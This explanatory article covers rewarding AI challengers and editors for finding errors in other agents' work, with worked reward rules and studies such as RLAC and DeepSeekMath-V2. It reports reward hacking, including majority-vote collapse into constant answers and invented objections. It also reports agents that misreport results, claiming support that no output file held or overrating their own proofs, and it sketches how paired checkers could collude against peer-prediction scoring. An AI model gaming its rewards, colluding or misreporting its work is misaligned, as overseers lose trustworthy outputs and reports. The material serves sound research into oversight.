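# Challengers and editors: rewarding one AI agent for finding errors in another's work

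## What a challenger does and what an editor does

A challenger is an AI agent that looks for errors in another agent's work and reports them. An editor tries to improve the work by rewriting it or advising on the rewrite. The agent whose work they examine is called the proposer. Developers use both because language models' mistakes read as fluently as their correct work, and because models now produce more than people can check. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns mathematics and programming, where a test or an answer key can show which agent was right.

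Suppose a proposer has written this function to tell whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The second line returns "true" whenever the year is divisible by 4. That works for every year from 1901 to 2099, so most users would never notice a problem. It fails for 1900, because century years have no leap day unless they are divisible by 400.

A challenger that catches the fault returns an objection and leaves the function alone: line 2 is wrong for 1900, where the function gives "true" and the correct answer is "false". An editor returns a new function:

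```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

### Three questions about the roles

What earns the agent its reward? Who may change the text? What record of the error remains for a reader to inspect?

The challenger's reward depends on its objection. Somebody runs the function on 1900, gets the wrong answer and credits the challenger, even if nobody repairs the line. The editor's reward depends on how the new function performs, which somebody can test on a few hundred different years without stating what was wrong with the old one.

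Only the editor touches the code, and this cuts both ways. Its version works at once, while the challenger leaves a broken function in place until someone acts. But suppose the editor had stopped at `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. That line gets 1900 right and 2000 wrong, so the repair of one fault has brought in another, in a year that far more users care about. A challenger cannot do this kind of damage. Its typical mistake is the false alarm, such as an objection that the original function fails for 2000. (It does not: 2000 was a leap year.)

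The challenger leaves a record of the error, a sentence naming a line and an input, which a stranger can check in seconds. The editor leaves a second version of the work. Readers can compare it with the original to work out what changed, though perhaps not why, but without the original they have no sign that there was an error.

### Agents, prompts and rewards

In this literature, an agent is a language model together with the software that runs it, called the harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) writes this as agent = model + harness. The model generates text. The harness controls what the model reads, stores its results and lets it use tools, for instance to run the leap-year function on 1900.

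A developer can turn an agent into a challenger by prompting, which means giving it an instruction such as "Find the faults in this function, but do not rewrite it." "Reward" is then only figurative, because prompting does not change the model and nothing the agent earns affects how it behaves next time.

Training, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm shifts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from an answer key, a test run, or a judge, which is a person or model that reads the work and gives a verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model vote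 eight times on each mathematical solution and used the share of favourable votes as the solver's reward.

A model in training can also raise its score without getting better at the task by exploiting errors in the scoring rule, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the faulty leap-year function gets full marks if the tests cover only the years 2020 to 2025. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. A challenger rewarded for every objection does best by objecting to everything, and an editor rewarded for a judge's approval may get it with text that only looks more careful.

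### Who objects and who revises

In many working systems, the answers to the three questions are less clear-cut than they are for the leap-year function, because a challenger objects and the proposer then revises. *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on the formal checking of AI mathematics, describes this cycle of proof, critique and revision as increasingly common.

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) keeps reviewing and editing unusually separate. A main agent writes code, a reviewer inspects it and writes a review, and a third agent, the critic, examines the review and may dispute it. The reviewer and critic can go back and forth for up to five rounds while the code stays frozen. The main agent edits the code only after they settle on a consistent review, and it updates a change log before the next review begins. The code therefore changes, as it would under an editor, but the objections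 are preserved in writing. All three agents work from prompts, and none trains on a reward.

Some developers enforce the separation in software rather than relying on the prompt. freeCodeCamp's *How to Apply GAN Architecture to Multi Agent Code Generation* describes a reviewer agent that cannot modify source code and can write only to a feedback file.

One system can also include both a challenger and an editor. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes such a system for automated machine-learning research. An executor agent produces code or a section of a manuscript. A reviewer, preferably from a different family of models, reads the files directly, gives a score and lists what needs fixing. The executor then revises until the score passes a threshold and no critical item remains, or until four rounds are complete. A separate routine edits the prose in five passes, which include checks for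 clutter and consistent terms. The system also keeps a ledger that ties each experimental claim to the evidence for or against it. The ledger was needed because executors sometimes produced misleading results, including claims that no output file supported, even without any training on the reviewer's score.

An agent that gives advice falls between a challenger and an editor. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant with a reviewer agent, a role taken from research on human writing teams, where a reviewer evaluates a document without helping to write it. The agent reads the current draft and the stated goal, but not the conversation behind them. It returns strengths, issues and suggested fixes, which the lead agent discusses with the human author. By suggesting fixes, it does part of an editor's work. When an adviser is trained on a reward, its role depends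 on what is rewarded. It is an editor if it is rewarded for the quality of the revised text, even if it never changes the text itself, and a challenger if it is rewarded for the errors it finds.

### The names in the papers

Few papers use the terms "challenger" and "editor", and there is no standard terminology yet. "Generator" and "critic" are the most common pair. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use "proposer" and "critic", while *ReasFlow* (2026), which presents a system for applied mathematics, has a prover and a verifier. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, as a generator, a verifier and a reviser, so one component finds faults and another fixes them. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, adds a validator,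 which is an outside check, such as a test run, that determines whether the fault the critic names is real.

| Work | Proposer | Challenger | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | proposer | critic | judge |
| Kenton and colleagues | generator, "Alice" | critic, "Bob" | judge |
| *RLAC* | generator | critic | validator |
| *ReasFlow* | prover | verifier | |
| *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, on Aletheia | generator | verifier | reviser (an editor) |
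| Qiu and Gill | main agent | reviewer | critic, which checks the review |
| Qiu and Gill, on the earlier system MARS | author | three reviewers | meta-reviewer, which merges the reviews and decides |
| Yang and colleagues | executor | reviewer | five-pass editing routine |
| Amar and colleagues | leader, with a human author | reviewer | monitor, which tracks progress |

The same word can name different jobs. Qiu and Gill's critic criticizes the review and leaves the code to the reviewer. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, which makes it more of a neutral checker than an advocate. In research on "prover-verifier games", which trains models to write solutions that a small model can evaluate, the verifier is a judge. Other papers use the terms "actor" and "critic", which come from older reinforcement learning, where the critic is a numerical estimate of future reward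 rather than an agent that writes criticism. In work on models that train on problems they create, "proposer" or "challenger" often means the agent that sets the problems.

### Adversarial collaboration among people

Yang and colleagues call their loop of executor and reviewer "adversarial collaboration", a phrase from psychology. Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, traced the idea to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. One of them would design an experiment, and the other would agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict their own theory. When that result came in, the loser would find a reason within minutes why it proved nothing, which Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit".

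A later dispute, with Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec over what people regret, led him to write a protocol. (Latham and Locke had carried out a similar collaboration in 1988, though he did not know about it.) A harder dispute with Ralph Hertwig needed an arbiter, Barbara Mellers, and the resulting protocol made the arbiter responsible for keeping records. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes the procedure as researchers now understand it. The rivals identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the matter, collect it jointly and publish the results together, whichever side they support.

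Participants in adversarial collaborations seldom change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars in 13 such projects. The projects took more effort at the outset than ordinary ones and rarely produced a clear winner. More often, the participants came away with a better understanding of the problem, though nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

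AI set-ups share the idea of fixing the test in advance, but little else. In *RLAC* the validator is in place before the critic writes anything, and Yang and colleagues define the reviewer's rubric and pass mark beforehand. But a designer chose these tests, not the agents, and the challenger has no rival theory at stake. One advantage of the AI set-ups is that, under *RLAC*, the validator's finding goes straight into the reward, so the losing agent can't explain it away. The closer human parallel is probably the scientific "red team", which *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes as a related practice in which researchers look for errors in each other's work, preferably early in a project.

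### Why fault-finding tolerates an unreliable agent

Precision is the share of a challenger's objections that are right. Recall is the share of actual errors it finds. If a program has ten errors and a challenger raises eight objections, six of them right, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Papers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

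A challenger can easily raise its recall by sacrificing precision. If it objects to every line, it misses nothing but is nearly useless. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns, and the critic endorsed them all and added a speculative bug of its own. The model that graded the review marked three of the five comments as fabricated, so precision was at most 40%. A false alarm, meaning an objection to a right answer, is different from what Elasky and colleagues call a "false positive", which is a judge's acceptance of a wrong answer.

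How much low precision matters depends on what happens to the objections. The mathematician Terence Tao (2025) drew a useful contrast between "blue team" and "red team" work. His opening post, which the grugq (2025) quoted in a newsletter, uses the terms as they are normally used in cybersecurity, where the blue team builds a secure system and the red team looks for its vulnerabilities. Tao then extended them to software, where testing is red-team work, and to mathematics, where some collaborators offer speculative ideas and others check the arguments and doubt whether the approach can work.

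One weak part can ruin what a blue team builds, whereas a bad objection can be discarded. Tao therefore thought that unreliable AI tools might do better at criticising the work of human experts than at replacing it. In summarising this argument, qsort's *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity* includes the condition that experienced members of the team must filter what the unreliable ones report. For example, a programmer who knows the calendar can dismiss a false alarm about how the leap-year function handles the year 2000 in a few seconds, but an editor that acts on the same mistaken belief breaks the function.

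AI has since moved well into blue-team work. Liu's history of 2026 includes the disproof in May of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. That weakens the advice to keep AI on the critical side, but the asymmetry behind it remains. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026, and within days a sign error had invalidated three and fourteen more had needed revision.

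The filter can also be an agent. In OSVerify, a proof-checking system that Liu presents as part of his own group's work, one agent proposes errors and another validates them. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, the system found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked.

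## What to reward: objections, agreement or correct verdicts

Suppose a proposer submits 100 answers, 90 of them correct and 10 wrong. A challenger either objects to each answer or approves it. Its developer wants it to find the ten errors without raising too many false alarms, and has to express that wish as a reward. Four simple rules are:

- one point for each real error the challenger exposes
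- one point each time its verdict matches a second challenger's
- one point for each correct verdict, whether an objection or an approval
- one point for each real error, minus two for each false alarm

The table shows what four kinds of challenger would earn. One always objects and another always approves, both without reading the answers. A thorough challenger finds eight of the ten errors but also raises nine false alarms. A selective one finds six errors and raises two false alarms. Under the agreement rule, each challenger has a partner of the same kind, and the two make mistakes independently of each other.

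| Reward rule | Always objects | Always approves | Thorough | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors exposed | 10 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Agreement with a partner | 100 | 100 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| Correct verdicts | 10 | 90 | 89 | 94 |
| Real errors, minus 2 per false alarm | −170 | 0 | −10 | 2 |

### When it pays not to read

Under a constant-sum reward, the proposer receives r and the challenger receives 1 − r. Let r be 0 when an objection succeeds and 1 otherwise. The challenger gets nothing for a failed objection or for approving, so it loses nothing by objecting and may gain. It should therefore object to all 100 answers. If a fallible judge upholds one false alarm in twenty, objecting to the 90 correct answers gives the challenger another 4.5 points on average, and the proposer loses the same amount. Telling the challenger to be honest may not help, because a constant-sum reward can override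 that instruction in training.

Rewarding agreement removes any incentive to object or even to read the answers. Two challengers that always approve earn the maximum of 100 points no matter how many answers are wrong. If they start reading, they lose points, because even careful readers sometimes disagree.

A developer with an answer key can instead reward each correct verdict with one point. But if 90 of 100 answers are right, always approving earns 90 points, and the thorough challenger, which finds eight of the ten errors, earns only 89. Weighting solves this problem by making a correct verdict on a wrong answer count nine times as much as one on a right answer, so each group is worth 90 points. Always approving and always objecting then both earn 90 out of 180, while the thorough challenger earns 153 and the selective one 142.

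The right weights depend on how much harm each mistake does. Elasky and colleagues argue that when verdicts are used to train a proposer, accepting a wrong answer does the most harm, because it rewards an invalid solution. Their critics also tended to make that mistake, endorsing a wrong answer in 7–20% of cases, while fabricated objections made up 0.8–1.7% on a set of science questions and 3.0–10.7% on programming contests.

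*ReCrit* (2026) rewards a critic based on the revision its comments lead to, with a separate weight for each outcome, which makes the reward similar to an editor's. The largest bonus is for turning a wrong solution into a right one, and the largest penalty is for making a right one wrong. Leaving a right solution intact earns a smaller bonus, and leaving a wrong one wrong incurs a weak penalty, since the model may not know the answer. A reward for final correctness alone would be the same for a corrected solution and one that was correct from the start.

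How well the critic learns also depends on whether it gives the verdict itself or has to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of reward, using an answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded directly for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy for the critic to learn much from, or too resistant to changing its first assessment.

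### The price of a false alarm

The fourth rule can be tuned with a little algebra. Let p be the probability that an answer contains a real error, given everything the challenger has read. The challenger receives b for exposing a real error and pays c for a false alarm. On average, an objection is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × c

and approving is worth 0. Objecting pays only when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

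p > c / (b + c).

When c = 2b, as in the table, the threshold is 2/3. Only 8 of the thorough challenger's 17 objections (47%) are right, so it loses points overall. If it drops the objections it is least sure of, it may come to resemble the selective challenger, whose objections are right 75% of the time.

The other rules have thresholds too. With c = 0 the threshold is 0, which is the constant-sum problem again. Paying equally for all correct verdicts makes it worthwhile for the challenger to object when p exceeds 1/2, and the nine-fold weighting lowers that threshold to 1/10. A developer can therefore choose b and c by estimating how much time each kind of error wastes. If a missed bug wastes five hours of a programmer's time and a false alarm wastes ten minutes, b should be 30 times c, and the challenger should object whenever p exceeds 1/31, or about 3%.

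All this requires a way to tell a real error from a false alarm, such as a validator or another agent that checks the objections (meta-verification). Some developers write point values like these into a prompt instead of training on them.

A fixed price has another weakness, which is that p falls as the proposer improves. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, borrow a model from the economics of law enforcement, with a "solver" as the proposer and an "auditor" as the challenger. Their auditor also pays a cost for each audit. Auditing is worthwhile only when

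r_catch − r_audit − p_align × (r_catch + r_fp) > 0,

where r_catch is the bonus for a real error, r_audit the cost of an audit, r_fp the charge for a false alarm and p_align the probability that the solver's answer is sound. With free audits this is the threshold c/(b + c) in another form. If 90% of answers are sound and the auditor knows nothing more about any one of them, a charge above one-ninth of the bonus is enough to silence it. But the model's solver gains something from a persuasive wrong answer, so once the auditor goes quiet, the solver goes back to producing them.

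Neither agent can therefore settle on doing the same thing every time. At the only equilibrium, the solver gives sound answers with probability (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp), which is only 1/3 when r_catch is 1, r_fp is 2 and r_audit is 0. Penalizing the solver more harshly does not raise this probability and only reduces how often the auditor needs to check. The model is pessimistic in one respect, since its auditor decides how often to object without learning anything from the particular answer. But it explains why a challenger may lose its incentive to check just as the proposer starts to look reliable.

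Agarwal and colleagues' solution was to keep changing the rewards. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor either wrote a single test meant to make the program fail or abstained. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well each had served the developer's goals. The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but it stayed at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards.

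On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the adaptive version again submitted fewer wrong programs than the version trained with a simple fixed reward (57% against 84%). But it solved fewer problems because it abstained much more often. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Majority vote as a training reward

Rewarding agreement is attractive because nobody needs to know the right answer. Most of the experiments use a single model, which answers the same question many times and earns a point for each answer that matches the most common one. There is no challenger, but the incentive is the same as for two agents rewarded for agreeing with each other.

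In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 32 attempts at each problem. The model's accuracy on new problems rose at first. At its peak, it was roughly double the original accuracy on all three training sets, and on two of them it matched the best accuracy from training with an answer key.

The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Longer training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

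*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also shows a model partway through this change. After 846 steps of majority-vote training, a 3-billion-parameter model answers two science questions, one about how to prepare a sugar solution and one about the maximum speed of a wheel. It works out the correct result for each in its reasoning, then gives 0 as its final answer to both. Every attempt ends in 0, so every attempt matches the majority and earns full reward.

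The early gains and the later collapse both happen because training reinforces the majority answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 60% of its attempts. The majority answer will usually be right, and training makes the model give it more often. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer usually wins the vote. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote by more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply as questions get harder. *PowerFlow* (2026) includes a proof that, in a simplified setting, majority-vote training ends with the model giving one answer with certainty.

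Taking more votes does not solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a vote can mislead. A small sample may miss the answer the model gives most often, and more attempts can correct this. But more attempts do not help if the model's most common answer is wrong.

More problems can even make things worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that a habit that pushes every answer the same way, such as a preference for 0, is rewarded on all the problems at once, while a skill specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem. In the paper's experiments, blocking these shared shifts in the answers prevented collapse entirely, and allowing them again brought it back.

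He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with several rewards for a model's own confidence. All of them improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. The timing of the decline depended mainly on how often the original model was right when it was confident, and much less on engineering choices. They conclude that such rewards strengthen a model's existing preferences rather than teach it anything new. The rewards remain useful on small sets of problems, where training settles before the model can develop a general bad habit.

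Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- stopping at the peak, which they could locate with an answer key for just 1% of the problems
- taking the majority answers from the original model, so that they did not drift during training
- training only on the easiest third of the problems

Another approach is to take the votes from a different model. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained two models side by side and rewarded each for matching the other's majority answer. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose by 3.0–7.9% over the original models, and training stayed stable where self-voting collapsed. The benefit depended on the models making different mistakes. Models from different families kept disagreeing and correcting each other for longer than models from the same family, which soon agreed on nearly everything. This is the best evidence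 so far for agreement as a reward, but the method doesn't protect against errors that both models share.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a more careful way to pay for agreement. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out the method in 2005 as a way to elicit honest feedback from people when nobody can check the truth. It pays for a report to the extent that the report helps to predict what someone else will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it for language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one agent's answer, first without seeing the other agent's answer and then after seeing it. The agent that supplied the clue earns

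log P(partner's answer, given mine) − log P(partner's answer).

Suppose two thorough challengers from the running example each review the 100 answers, and an expert sees their verdicts but not the answers. Each challenger objects to 17 answers, so the expert starts with a 17% chance that the partner will object to any given one. If the challengers' mistakes are independent, both of them object to 7.3 answers on average, and both approve 73.3. The scores, in natural logarithms, are then:

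| My verdict | Partner's verdict | Its probability before mine | Its probability after mine | My score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | object | 17% | 43% | +0.93 |
| object | approve | 83% | 57% | −0.37 |
| approve | object | 17% | 12% | −0.37 |
| approve | approve | 83% | 88% | +0.06 |

When a challenger and its partner both approve an answer, the challenger earns almost nothing, because the expert expected them to approve anyway. A shared objection earns about fifteen times as much. Over 100 answers, an honest challenger earns 4.0 points on average. If it switches to approving everything while its partner stays honest, it loses 1.2 points.

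Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that generalizes this. If all the agents start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to depart from it, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. Real models start with different beliefs, but a second theorem shows that the result holds approximately for a large and varied pool of agents.

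The theorems cover only agents that deviate alone, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that collusion is an unsolved problem. In the example, if both challengers start approving everything and the expert does not adjust its estimates, each challenger earns 6.2 points per 100 answers, more than it would earn by being honest. If the expert notices the pattern, it will predict every verdict in advance, and the reward will drop to zero.

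But the pair could also agree to object whenever an answer has an even number of lines. If half the answers do, each agent's verdict can be predicted with certainty from the other's, and even an expert that has learned how their verdicts are correlated would award about 69 points. The expert could detect this only by looking at the answers themselves. A shared misconception is a problem even without collusion, because one agent's honest mistake then helps to predict the other's.

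Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used peer-prediction scores to pick better and worse answers for further training, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Scores from an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters worked better for this purpose than direct judgments from a 7-billion-parameter model.

In separate tests, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. None of the models in these experiments had practised colluding to game the score, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work against models that had.

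### The economic case for partisans

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the standard economic argument for paying a challenger to take one side instead of having a neutral agent look for both the strengths and the weaknesses of an answer. Tirole had already presented a simple version, based on ideas he developed with Dewatripont, in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993).

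A decision-maker must choose among policy A, policy B and the status quo. Searching for evidence for either policy costs an investigator K and succeeds with probability x. Evidence for only one policy leads to its adoption, but evidence for both cancels out and leaves the status quo in place. The employer can base pay only on the decision, as when a client pays a lawyer for winning and not for the quality of the arguments.

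Suppose each search succeeds with probability x = 0.6, and a single investigator earns a fee whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. If it searches on only one side, it has a 60% chance of earning the fee. If it searches on both, the decision moves only when exactly one search succeeds, which has a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second search takes effort and makes the fee less likely, so the investigator skips it. The same is true for any x above 1/2.

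Two advocates, each paid only if its side wins, have no such conflict. Each wins with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, so a fee of K/0.24, about 4.2K, covers the cost of searching. The second advocate can be paid less if it searches after the first has reported, as a challenger does when it reads a finished answer. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) shows that the second advocate's fee can then depend on what the first found. In this example, K/0.6, about 1.7K, is enough.

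How far this applies to AI agents depends on the assumptions. The effort of searching matters little, because even if searching were effortless, the second search would still cut the investigator's chance of a fee from 60% to 48%. The restriction on pay matters far more. Tirole notes that a single investigator does as well as two advocates if the employer can pay for each piece of evidence. Developers can often do this in programming, where each failing test is evidence they can count and reward. The argument for advocates is therefore stronger for work that nobody can test, but there are fewer experiments on such work.

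The model also assumes that the evidence is genuine. Beniers and colleagues state that their agents can neither forge nor conceal it. Tirole expects an advocate who happens to find evidence for the other side to conceal it, so the status quo sometimes survives when it should not. Forgery is a bigger concern with language models, which can produce a convincing objection to a correct answer. Shin's (1998) model, in which the parties could withhold evidence but not falsify it, always favoured two partisans over one neutral investigator. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) describes how the neutral investigator is sometimes the better choice when the parties can misrepresent the facts.

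Above all, the decision-maker has to draw the right conclusion from what the advocates produce. Tirole assumes this and calls it "a strong assumption". It is even stronger when the decision-maker is a model less capable than the agents it judges, as the slow progress of Kenton and colleagues' critic suggests.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that a neutral AI investigator would have the same problem, because it would need a reward for seeking the truth, which is what developers are already trying to construct. The paper adds that AI removes one objection to adversarial trials, the unequal skill of the lawyers, since the same model can argue both sides.

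Another reply is that a judge may need less understanding than Tirole's model requires. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a judge who hears from an expert and a less-informed rival without knowing which is which. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth, though a judge who knows more at the start is more likely to identify the expert.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) considers a judge who can check whether an example is genuine but cannot weigh its importance. In its illustration, two economists disagree about the minimum wage, and each must submit four historical examples. One has 32 to choose from and the other has 8. The judge announces a random ranking of all possible sets of four and picks the economist who submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the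 other only 70, so the better-supported side wins about 99.8% of the time. The judge must still verify all eight submitted examples, because an economist who could invent examples would have an unlimited supply.

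## Challengers whose objections are checked

A language model rewarded for finding errors can invent them. The most direct way to reject false objections is to test each claimed error before rewarding the challenger. A developer can run a program to check for a claimed bug, or look up a date to check a claimed mistake in a biography, but an objection to a mathematical proof usually needs another trained model to assess it. Some developers plant the errors themselves so that they know in advance what the challenger should find.

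### One objection, one check

*RLAC*, which appeared in November 2025, has the simplest design. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes several drafts for the same task.
2. The challenger reads a draft and names one point where it is probably wrong, such as a factual claim in a biography or an input that a program will mishandle.
3. The validator checks that point and nothing else.
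4. If the draft fails the check, the challenger gets 1 and the proposer gets 0. Otherwise the proposer gets 1 and the challenger gets 0.
5. Training makes the proposer more likely to write drafts like the ones that survived, and the challenger more likely to raise objections like the ones that the validator upheld.

Like other constant-sum rewards, this one gives the challenger no reason to withhold objections. But a reliable validator rejects false alarms, and the challenger can raise only one objection, so it does best by naming the most likely error. Because it cannot approve a draft, its objection to a flawless one is always a false alarm.

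One check can stand in for many because a single failure is enough to make an output wrong. Let R be 1 if an output passes a particular check and 0 if it fails. The output is correct only if the lowest value of R, over all possible checks, is 1. Finding that lowest value by brute force may be impossible, since a program can have endless possible inputs, so the challenger learns to guess where it lies. The two agents are then playing the game

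max over proposers, min over challengers, of the average R.

With the leap-year function, for instance, a challenger that picks 1900 settles the matter in one run.

The first experiment used short biographies of people on Wikipedia, 120 for training and 50 for testing. The validator was FactScore, a tool that checked whether the named claim appeared in the draft and agreed with Wikipedia. The two main comparison methods were FactTune-FS, which uses the same tool to check every claim in every draft, and ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each draft a single score without looking anything up. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight sentences per person.

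| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| *RLAC* | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

*RLAC*'s main advantage over FactTune-FS was that it needed less than a fifth as many checks. It was only two percentage points more accurate, and its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. The reduction in checks was smaller for four-sentence biographies (4.4-fold, against 5.7-fold), as one would expect if it comes from not rechecking facts that are already right.

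The second experiment was in programming, where the challenger proposed test cases. Training on 2,000 problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a group of benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2. AceCoder-Rule, which rewards programs for passing ready-made tests, reached 52.3 with about eleven times as many problems. *RLAC* also ran far fewer tests, 192,000 against 7.86 million. Running tests takes little compute, though, and the harder problem in programming is that nobody can list all the tests worth running.

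The challenger has to keep learning for this to work. When the researchers stopped training it, the proposer quickly learned to avoid the kinds of error the challenger looked for. In programming, the share of that challenger's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the share for a challenger that kept training stayed above 39%.

In the biographies, the proposer avoided the frozen challenger's objections partly by writing less, which a validator that checks only what a draft contains cannot penalize. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the frozen challenger reached 82.5% accuracy, slightly better than the 81.7% with a learning challenger. But it stated only 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the model trained with the learning challenger stated 21.6.

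### Paying for the reasons as well as the score

No lookup or test run can tell whether a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is sound. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a challenger for such proofs, which they call a verifier. It reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs in the same way, and the verifier's first reward depended on how close it came to their score:

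R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

This rewards the verifier for its score but not for its list of problems. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a small case. A verifier that predicts 0.5 but reports a sign error that does not exist still earns the full reward. It has learned to recognize weak proofs, perhaps from their general style, and to attach any plausible criticism.

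Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It considers whether the problems in a report really exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 if it does not, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a good score can't make up for a bad reason. The verifier that invented the sign error now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If it finds the skipped case but treats it as fatal and predicts 0, it earns at most 0.5.

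With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from it, so some of the improvement could be reward hacking.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter verifier, rewarding one only for its verdicts and the other for its reasons as well. They compared the verdicts with those of human experts on 94 proofs that neither version had seen in training. The version also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and both accepted about the same share of valid proofs. The difference amounts to fewer than five proofs, but the result suggests that rewarding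 sound reasons does not make the verdicts worse and may improve them.

Once Shao and colleagues had a verifier, they used its scores to train a proposer to write proofs. They noticed that the proposer, when asked to assess its own proof in the same response, tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the proposer submit a self-assessment with each proof, and rewarded both:

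R = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The proposer earns the self-assessment part of the reward by matching the verifier's score and giving sound reasons. A proposer that submits a worthless proof and admits that it is worthless earns 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The best strategy is to find and repair faults in the proof before submitting it, so the proposer learns to act as its own challenger.

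As the proposer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. People labelled these examples at first. Later the system ran the verifier many times on each proof and used meta-verification to vote on every report of a problem. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported problem held up, it received a score of 1. Other proofs went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It relies on objections being easier to check than to find, which is also why *RLAC* uses a validator.

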